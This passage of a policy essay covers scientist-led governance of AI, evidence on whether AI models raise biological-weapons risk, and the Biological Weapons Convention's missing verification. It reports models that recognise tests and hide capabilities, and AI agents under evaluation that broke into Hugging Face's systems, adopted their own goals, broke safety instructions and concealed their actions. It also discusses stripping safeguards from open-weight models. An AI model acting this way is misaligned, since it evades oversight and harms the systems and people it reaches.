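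That race is about the closest history comes to a direct test of crowding out, because the field and many of the people were the same before and after the money arrived. Compliance seems to have weakened as the potential profits grew. But scientists were also becoming less afraid of the experiments, and in 1977 another conference dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become dangerous. Some people may have broken the rules because they no longer believed in them. Imperiale and Casadevall add that private companies with no NIH funding followed the guidelines voluntarily, so commercial competition did not end restraint altogether.

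### What the conference left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the Asilomar meeting, told the opening session that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting would not discuss it. One working group had wanted an international treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. Cobb (2025) reports in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the organisers left this proposal out because participants disagreed about whether it infringed the freedom of research. Berg replaced it with a vaguer sentence about experiments that scientists should not do with the containment then available.

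In the last minutes of the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to use recombinant DNA in weapons. Scientists could put pressure on colleagues who wanted to publish and win grants, but not on a government that was hiding its work. The same limit applies to any agreement among scientists on military AI.

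The public was also missing from the conference. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The conference never formally discussed the letter, and Brenner later said that most people had read it and thrown it away. None of the group attended, and one member explained that being the only left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

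The organisers got a quick agreement partly by inviting only specialists, but this led to opposition afterwards. Fredrickson describes roughly five years of hearings, draft laws, lawsuits and angry town meetings in places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts. Scientists who agree among themselves on how to handle AI would still have to persuade everyone else, and far more people use AI now than had heard of recombinant DNA then.

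### Epistemic communities

Political scientists call a group like the one at Asilomar an "epistemic community". Peter Haas used the term in 1992 for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for testing claims, and a wish for policy to reflect what they know. Haas argued that governments turn to such groups when uncertain about a problem, and may even learn from them what their own interests are.

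In his best-known example, Mediterranean countries that distrusted one another agreed to clean up their shared sea. Marine scientists had gained influence in some national ministries, and the governments where they had the most influence tended to support the clean-up most. So expertise mattered most when the experts also held positions that let them use it. This was also true at Asilomar, where one of the organisers, Maxine Singer, worked at the NIH.

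AI researchers meet some parts of this definition better than others. They broadly share standards for testing claims but disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI and why it would happen. A government that hears conflicting advice can choose the advice it likes. Some of what looks like states and firms crowding out scientists may therefore result from disagreement among the scientists themselves.

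### Who has the models and the people

Companies could crowd scientists out simply by owning what scientists need for their work. Of 95 notable models released in 2025 that Stanford HAI classified by origin, 87 came from industry, one came from academia, five were built by companies and universities together, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42. Companies also carry out the training runs that use the most compute. Industry's share of notable models has grown steadily over the past decade, and academics have lost ground.

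Academia still leads industry in some parts of AI research. It produced 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024, while industry produced less than 12 per cent. Industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers of the year fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, although companies may be publishing less of what they find. In the United States and Canada, the number of new AI PhDs rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and they took jobs in academia instead of industry, reversing the earlier pattern, according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026).

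Many AI researchers work outside companies, but very few of them can build a frontier model or study its internals. Researchers who are independent of companies may also still depend on the state. About a quarter of China's AI publications come from government institutions, and industry produces a similar share of America's.

Only a handful of laboratories do the most important work in AI, as was true of recombinant DNA in 1975, and this should favour governance by scientists. A meeting of the leading developers could be much smaller than the conference Paul Berg organised at Asilomar that year. But no public funder can make the developers keep to what they agree.

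### What outsiders can find out

Secrecy is more damaging than the shortage of compute. In 2020 about half of notable models came with open training code. By 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four. Fudan University reports in a commentary on the AI Index that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

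Safety testing has a similar problem. The United Nations panel found that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual or hide what they can do, so a scientist who can only send a model questions may learn little from its answers. Some newer methods look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but using them on a closed model requires the company's permission. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have better access, but only because the companies invited them.

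This secrecy is better evidence of crowding out than the companies' share of the models, because the companies chose it and it increased as competition did. Anyone can still study an open-weight model in detail, which helps scientists judge the risk of biological misuse from such models. Independent scientists are least able to judge the risk of losing control of AI, because the most worrying behaviour may appear first in an unreleased model.

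### The United Nations panel

Governments can crowd scientists out by choosing who advises them or by ignoring the advice. The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must inform policy without prescribing it, and produce an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States and two are from China.

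According to the UN, the Secretary-General recommended the panel's members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. China's representative asked the panel to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core issue.

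The American representative had insisted on the vote. She cited sovereignty and called the panel and the UN's new dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

The panel has no regulatory power, so Washington was presumably worried about what its findings might lead to. The US opposition is unusually direct evidence for the crowding-out claim, since a government gave competition as a reason for opposing a scientific assessment. But the United States lost the vote and the panel went ahead, though Washington can still ignore it.

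The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, from the science of AI to the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel concluded that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The members reached broad consensus, though none had to endorse every point.

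For many governments, the panel is one of the few alternatives to relying on what companies tell them. It reports that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing it.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced an assessment of the incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more troubled that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict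 a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could stop a more capable system.

An international panel of scientists investigated OpenAI, a leading American company, within months and published an unwelcome result while world leaders were in New York. That counts against the idea that states and firms have silenced scientists. But the panel's authority is fragile, because it can only influence people who trust it. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's harsh findings about OpenAI make it hard to argue that the donors bought a favourable verdict, but a government that dislikes its next report can now cite those ties as an excuse to dismiss it.

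### Scientists on both sides of the rivalry

The *International AI Safety Report* has a narrower subject than the UN panel, concentrating on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned it. Its expert writers control the content and do not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. His dual role helps the two projects avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it makes agreement between them weaker confirmation than if different people led them.

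Bengio is also a leading participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. Because governments did not commission these meetings, the scientists could make recommendations. In Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, an AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai covered how countries might check that developers respect such limits.

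The dialogues show that leading scientists from both countries can agree on specific dangers while their governments compete. But the scientists still depend on those governments to let them travel and meet. No developer or government has to accept the red lines, and phrases such as "substantially help" leave open how much help is too much.

In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons, a kind of subject that the organisers of the 1975 conference there had kept off the agenda. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that they invited AI companies because the companies usually notice serious risks first, but that weapons experts are needed to judge whether a new ability creates a real danger. The meeting launched the Asilomar Process, which the organisers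 hope will become a standing forum where both groups decide which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles. Under these principles, humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and developers should assess dangerous abilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase. Countries that restrict access to dangerous abilities should also try to reduce other states' reasons for wanting them.

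At the first conference, in 1975, scientists voted on detailed rules for their own laboratories, and a funder adopted them almost at once. In 2026, by contrast, the conference's secretariat adopted broad principles based on the discussions, and no agency can withhold money from a company that ignores them. Including companies in the discussions might make practical rules possible, but it also gives them an early chance to weaken those rules. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that the industry "has often stopped short" of restricting its own valuable models.

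### Assessing, setting norms and controlling development

The crowding-out claim looks stronger or weaker depending on what scientists are trying to do.

Scientists have more official positions from which to assess AI risks than they did in 2022, and governments created the most important ones. Crowding out in risk assessment comes mainly from companies that withhold information. Independent scientists can still warn of a danger, but often only after a developer has discovered it or an accident has exposed it.

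Scientists have had some success in persuading companies to worry about particular dangers. The idea of matching precautions to risk has also spread from biology to AI. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its 2023 safety framework on the American government's biosafety levels. But companies set and apply their own thresholds, so outside scientists have much less influence over how strict the rules are than over which dangers they cover.

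Two appeals for a pause show how little control scientists now have over AI development. Eleven scientists signed the 1974 appeal, and researchers stopped the experiments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, and no leading developer paused.

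Comparing the 2023 letter with the request from Berg's committee exaggerates the effect of ownership, because the letter asked for much more. Berg's committee wanted to postpone a few kinds of experiment, whereas a pause in 2023 would have stopped the main work of several companies. Still, most signatories had no training runs of their own to stop, and the companies that did risked losing money and falling behind their competitors.

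In an earlier case, about 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, petitioned President Truman in July 1945 not to use it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. The government owned the project, the country was at war, and the petition changed nothing. Scientists seem to control a technology only when they own the work or its funders adopt their rules. The claim that states and firms crowd out governance by scientists is therefore strongest when governance means control over a technology, although scientists had such control only in unusual circumstances to begin with.

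A government could recreate some of those circumstances. The NIH attached conditions to grants, and a government could attach similar ones to licences to release a model or contracts to supply the military. Rivalry makes governments less willing to impose conditions that slow their own companies down, so states and firms can reinforce each other in crowding out governance by scientists. If the US and Chinese governments were willing, scientists could write the detailed rules for them, much as they did for the NIH.

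### Scientists who work for companies

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. This does not necessarily mean they have all been crowded out of governance, because the scientists at Asilomar also had careers and grants at stake in the experiments they restricted. But Berg could give up an experiment without asking an owner, whereas a scientist at an AI company who thinks a model is dangerous has to convince managers, and may have to resign if that fails.

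Some company scientists clearly have influence. Dario Amodei, who delayed Anthropic's next model in November, is a physicist by training, and safety testers at several developers have changed how their companies release models. But in June 2024, some current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter arguing that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Outsiders hear about advice a company followed much more often than advice it rejected, so the public record probably makes company scientists look more influential than they are.

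Haas's marine scientists also gained influence by working inside the organisations that made decisions. A company scientist can do the same, and may prevent more harm than an outside critic. But that influence is largely limited to the company. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an OpenAI employee's opinion of a Chinese model, and an American official would be just as wary of an expert from Alibaba. An international agreement needs assessments that both governments will accept, so it has to rely on scientists who can examine the models of both countries' companies without working for any of them.

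## How AI changes biological risk, and who can measure it

The United States and China could cooperate more easily against biological misuse if they agreed on how much AI adds to the risk. AI could increase the risk in two ways.

General models such as Claude or GPT could increase the number of people able to make a known pathogen by helping people with little training do work that now takes a specialist. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules, could help experts make something that does not exist in nature. These tools would add few possible attackers but could increase the harm done by the worst attack.

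General models are also starting to do the work of design tools. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on one biological design task the model did better on average than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists.

### Exams for models

The cheapest way to measure a model's ability is to give it an exam. The nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the best-known exam for biological risk, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists score about 22 per cent on average. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent.

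*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

These results are hard to explain as memorised textbook knowledge, because the questions are about troubleshooting, which people usually learn on the job. But the exam leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and a model developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Specialists also wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

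### Trials with people

An uplift trial comes closer to the real question. It compares people who have AI with similar people who have only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question and the novices had plenty of time. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were probably getting less out of them than they could have.

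The largest trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. Half the participants had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

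Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report how many completed the three core tasks, and how many people had expected to:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in one group succeeded and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 might have somewhat reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them, but the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks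 probably did not carry over to the laboratory.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and found that bad advice was a large part of what held people back. Many readers had taken the trial's result as proof that the obstacle was hands-on skill. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21 per cent) finished. But only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41 per cent. That figure may overstate the group's hands-on skill, since the people who chose correctly were perhaps the most able. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back,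 and cope better with badly written questions. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but nobody has published one yet.

Even a repeat of Active Site's trial would leave out much of a real attack. Participants were given an equipped laboratory and supplies, and they did the tasks as separate exercises. They did not have to obtain anything suspicious, avoid the police or release a pathogen. On the other hand, a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and might have studied biology. People with some training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask better questions and spot more errors. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of such people.

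### "We cannot rule it out"

American developers took precautions without waiting for a clear result. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out a dangerous degree of uplift, and Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as if it could. OpenAI still treats its models this way, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same classification to all three models in that family, including the cheapest.

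When a company says it cannot rule out uplift, it means that its tests are not good enough to show that its model doesn't help terrorists. The company has not found that the model does help them, but it has decided that being wrong would be worse than the burden of safeguards.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The company treats its recent models as having crossed the lower threshold, though it admits that it is hard to be sure.

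Anthropic has become less confident that its models fall below the higher threshold. In June 2026 it said that Mythos 5 remained below it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Three months later, the company asked biologists to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. No participant rated it as the equal of a world-leading specialist. It offered few new ideas, overstated how well its plans would work and presented some guesses as figures. Knowledgeable users caught these mistakes more often than others did.

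Anthropic says its newest model, Mythos 5.2, is also below the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the verdict, and doubts that this method will catch a dangerous model in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, wants outside groups to develop new tests and assess risks independently. Both criticisms seem right, because Anthropic is assessing its own product and its verdict rests on weaknesses that later models may not have.

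### Viruses that AI designed

The strongest evidence about biological design tools comes from *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), which reports that AI designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, posted the study as a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published it on 6 August 2026. It made the news both times, so the August headlines described results that had been public since the previous September.

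A genome language model learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The team used two, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design viruses, with the well-studied phage ΦX174 as a template. CAS, a scientific information service, reports that they built nearly 300 of the designs and that 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these viruses killed *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to the natural phage, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do. In November 2026, Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medicine breakthrough* (2026) reported that a patient with a life-threatening bacterial infection was the first to be treated with AI-designed viruses.

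Commentators disagree about how new the viruses are. Zimmer (2026) notes in the *New York Times* that scientists have long been able to make viruses from scratch, but they did so by copying or rearranging natural genomes. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* argues that the model went "off script" in ways that a human designer could not have planned, and that some of the results differ enough from any known phage to count as separate species. The blogger eukaryote (2026), who has studied phages, replies in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* that the researchers had tuned the model on close relatives of the template, so it mostly produced variations on its training data. The preprint's title called the phages "novel", a word that the published title omits.

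The study shows that AI can write a small viral genome that works, but not that it can design a virus that infects people, let alone one that spreads among them. ΦX174's genome is tiny, and CAS points out that as genomes get longer, the number of designs that a team must build and test grows much faster than the cost of computing them. The researchers could also find out cheaply which designs worked by checking whether bacteria died. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so its users can train it further on whatever data they choose.

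All of this took skilled scientists with a good laboratory, so the study provides little evidence about what novices could do. It is more relevant to what a state or a very well-funded group might do in several years.

### The sceptical case

Biological attacks by private groups have been rare, and most people who attempted them have failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody, and it turned to a chemical weapon. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have had little need for help from AI.

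Sceptics explain this record partly by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and cannot easily write down. An attacker who makes a pathogen also still has the problem of spreading it. AI can advise on making and spreading a pathogen, but it does not carry out either task. In an often-cited experiment, a drug-discovery model run in reverse proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, though turning a proposed molecule into a weapon would take much more work. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes the experiment and reports that quite a few scientists nevertheless consider existing precautions sufficient.

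States have had the skills to make biological weapons for decades but have mostly held back for reasons that better AI help with virology does not change. The weapons are slow and unpredictable, they can infect the attacker's own soldiers and citizens, and governments with nuclear or strong conventional forces have little need of them.

The reply to the argument from history is that fifty quiet years would also be likely if the risk were small but serious. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The world would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through fifty years without one, yet the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. If AI doubled the risk, the average toll would double too, but the chance of fifty quiet years would fall only to about 90 per cent, so nobody could detect the change from the historical record.

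*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) counters that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them. The Active Site trial has evidence for both sides. Most of the novices failed, but more than half of those without AI grew and maintained human cells, a task that the trial's designers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

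The argument about states is stronger, though not conclusive. The Soviet Union built its secret programme despite all these drawbacks. Unpredictability is also partly a technical problem, so better design tools could weaken one of the reasons for restraint. There is no public evidence that they have done so yet.

On balance, there is only a weak case that AI has already made a catastrophic attack likely. Precautions are much easier to justify, because bad or missing advice is the obstacle AI can remove most easily, and that obstacle seems to have shrunk a good deal since the laboratory trial.

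### Safeguards on a service and on a download

A company that runs its own model can layer its safeguards by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding separate filters that scan conversations and block some of them, and checking who its customers are. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

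The filters let through some dangerous requests and block some legitimate ones. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with 2025 models, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be used for harm. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model answered 99 per cent of safe biology prompts but refused only 66 per cent of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent. Strict filters frustrate legitimate researchers. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 after too many false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology.

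Monitoring also lets a company see what people try to do with its models. In September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might have supported weapons work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company blocked them although no law required it to. These users were scientists, whereas most public trials have focused on novices.

Almost all of these safeguards disappear when users can download the model. The filters and account checks run on the company's computers, so they do not come with the download. The model's tendency to refuse does come with it, but users can remove that with some additional training. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data lasts longer, but it may also make the model less useful to honest biologists, and a determined user can try to train the model on that material later.

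Anthropic first said in May 2025 that it could not rule out serious uplift. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in general, people have been able to download models of roughly that ability since about mid-2026, though these would be less capable than Mythos 5.2.

### How American and Chinese developers test

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the results of biological tests with each major model. Anthropic's tests include exams, exercises with outside experts and, for some models, uplift trials. Its testers mostly use a version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, OpenAI also trained a copy for biological misuse to see how far an attacker could get. OpenAI concluded that even this copy stayed below its "High" capability threshold.

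Chinese developers publish much less. DeepSeek, whose models are among the most widely downloaded, had released no results of biological-threat tests by mid-2026. It may test privately, but outsiders cannot rely on results they have not seen. The tests that Chinese law requires concentrate on political speech, as described earlier.

The most substantial Chinese work has come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025 it assessed Chinese and American models for several severe risks, using "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable danger. In biology and chemistry, it found no model past a red line but could not rule out that most of the models had passed the yellow line. Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting something close to this in the same months. However, the laboratory relied on exam-style tests, and there is no known Chinese equivalent of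 the Active Site trial.

Nationality explains only part of the difference. Meta, an American company, said it had run an uplift trial for its open-weight Llama 4 models but gave no figures. Developers who release weights have an incentive not to look for serious dangers or report them, because their only good safeguard would be to withhold the model. This affects China more than the United States, because far more of the leading Chinese models are open.

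### What diplomats would have to take on trust

A government negotiating over open-weight models needs to know how dangerous a model is with its safeguards removed, but American companies have less and less reason to share that information. Anthropic says that once it has safeguards in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is sensible for a company whose customers use only the protected service, but other governments then lose evidence they need to judge an equally capable open model.

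Openness also carries a risk, since a detailed account of where a model helped would be useful to an attacker. Active Site had biosecurity and national security experts approve its paper before publication, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is public only in redacted form. A Chinese official reading the report would see the company's conclusion without all the evidence for it, and would presumably suspect that the missing evidence was inconvenient or secret for military reasons.

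Few governments could check the results. To repeat the laboratory trial, a ministry would need a suitable laboratory, more than a hundred paid volunteers, two months, and unfiltered versions of the models, which only the developers can supply if the models are closed. The results would also come late. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, and by the time Rodriguez and colleagues explained them, the models were more than a year old. Exams are quicker, but the leading models now score so far above the experts that little can be learned from a gain of a few more points.

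Outside testers help, but there are few of them. SecureBio helped write the VCT, took part in the computer trial and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, argued against relying on tacit knowledge, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's permission. It may well be right on every point, but much of the public evidence comes from this one American organisation, whose purpose is to prevent biological disasters, and Beijing would probably want someone else to confirm it.

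Any government with competent biologists can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and test it without asking permission. American officials can learn a good deal about what DeepSeek's models can do, regardless of what DeepSeek publishes about them, but Chinese officials have no such access to Mythos. A joint assessment could start with open models from both countries, because neither side would have to reveal secrets to test them.

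Governments could also act before they can measure the risk well, as the companies did, by requiring safeguards unless a developer can show that its model does not need them. Washington and Beijing could adopt that rule even if they disagree about the size of the danger. Closed models would need filters and identity checks, which the leading American companies already have. But the rule might rule out releasing open models at all, so the burden would fall mostly on Chinese developers, who depend on open releases to reach users abroad.

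## The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing verification

Almost every government has promised not to make biological weapons and to stop anyone on its territory from making them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has 189 parties, including the United States, China and Russia, so it is the obvious starting point for an agreement on AI and biological misuse. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties on 7 December 2026 that the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

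### A ban on purposes

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The treaty does not list forbidden agents. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to use in an attack, and a stock far larger than vaccine work could need is evidence that it is meant for an attack. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from the treaty talks, points out that a ban of this kind also covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet.

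The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers AI-designed viruses as well as natural ones. The bacteriophages that King and colleagues made with a genome language model are legal because they kill bacteria and have a medical use, but a virus that a state designed with the same software to make people ill would be illegal. Article I also bans development, so the state would probably break the treaty before anyone built the virus, although the treaty does not define when work on a computer becomes development.

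The convention does not clearly cover AI models. A general-purpose model is not a biological agent, and its developer did not design it to deliver one, so a country whose company releases a model that could help a terrorist has probably not breached Article I. Article III forbids states from helping others acquire biological weapons, but a government that lets a company publish a model's weights is not obviously helping anyone in particular.

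Article IV of the Convention requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" banned activities on its territory. Guthrie (2025) stresses that this duty covers private companies and individuals as well as government laboratories. But each government decides what is necessary. One might conclude that it must require AI developers to test their models and DNA suppliers to screen orders, while another might think a criminal law against making biological weapons is enough. Guthrie notes that some countries have no specific legislation because their parliaments have not found time to pass it, and that others cannot afford to enforce the laws they have.

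### Promises without inspectors

The parties monitor one another mainly through voluntary reports. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information every year on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Nobody checks these reports, and a state that sends none faces no penalty. Guthrie counts 113 reports for 2024, a relatively high number, but about two-fifths of the parties sent nothing.

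A state that suspects another of violating the convention can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and the Council may investigate. Any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The Secretary-General can also investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their production.

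The treaty's only permanent staff are a four-person support unit in Geneva. The parties hold a review conference about every five years and decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision. Some governments also insist that the annual meetings between conferences cannot make decisions. Guthrie reports that during the 2025 talks someone asked why the same states could be trusted to make the right decision only once every five years.

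### The secret Soviet programme

The negotiators of 1972 left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union would not accept them. Giving up biological weapons without inspections also seemed safe enough to Western governments, which thought the weapons had little military value. President Nixon had already renounced them for the United States in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. From the early 1970s the government hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drugs and vaccines organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and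 President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

Russia then agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits to suspicious sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, before any outsider had seen the main Russian military laboratories. The American government still maintains that Russia has an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

People draw opposite lessons from this history. It shows that a large state can cheat for two decades when nobody is allowed to inspect it. But Biopreparat did make vaccines and medicines, so an inspector visiting one of its plants might have seen what the Soviet government said was there.

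### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet revelations and the 1991 war with Iraq, which also had a secret programme, the parties tried to add inspections. In September 1993, a group of government experts identified 21 possible measures, some on-site and others remote, and concluded that some of them would strengthen the treaty. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol, and by the spring of 2001 its chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

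That text would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, asked about anything unclear, and investigated when one party accused another.

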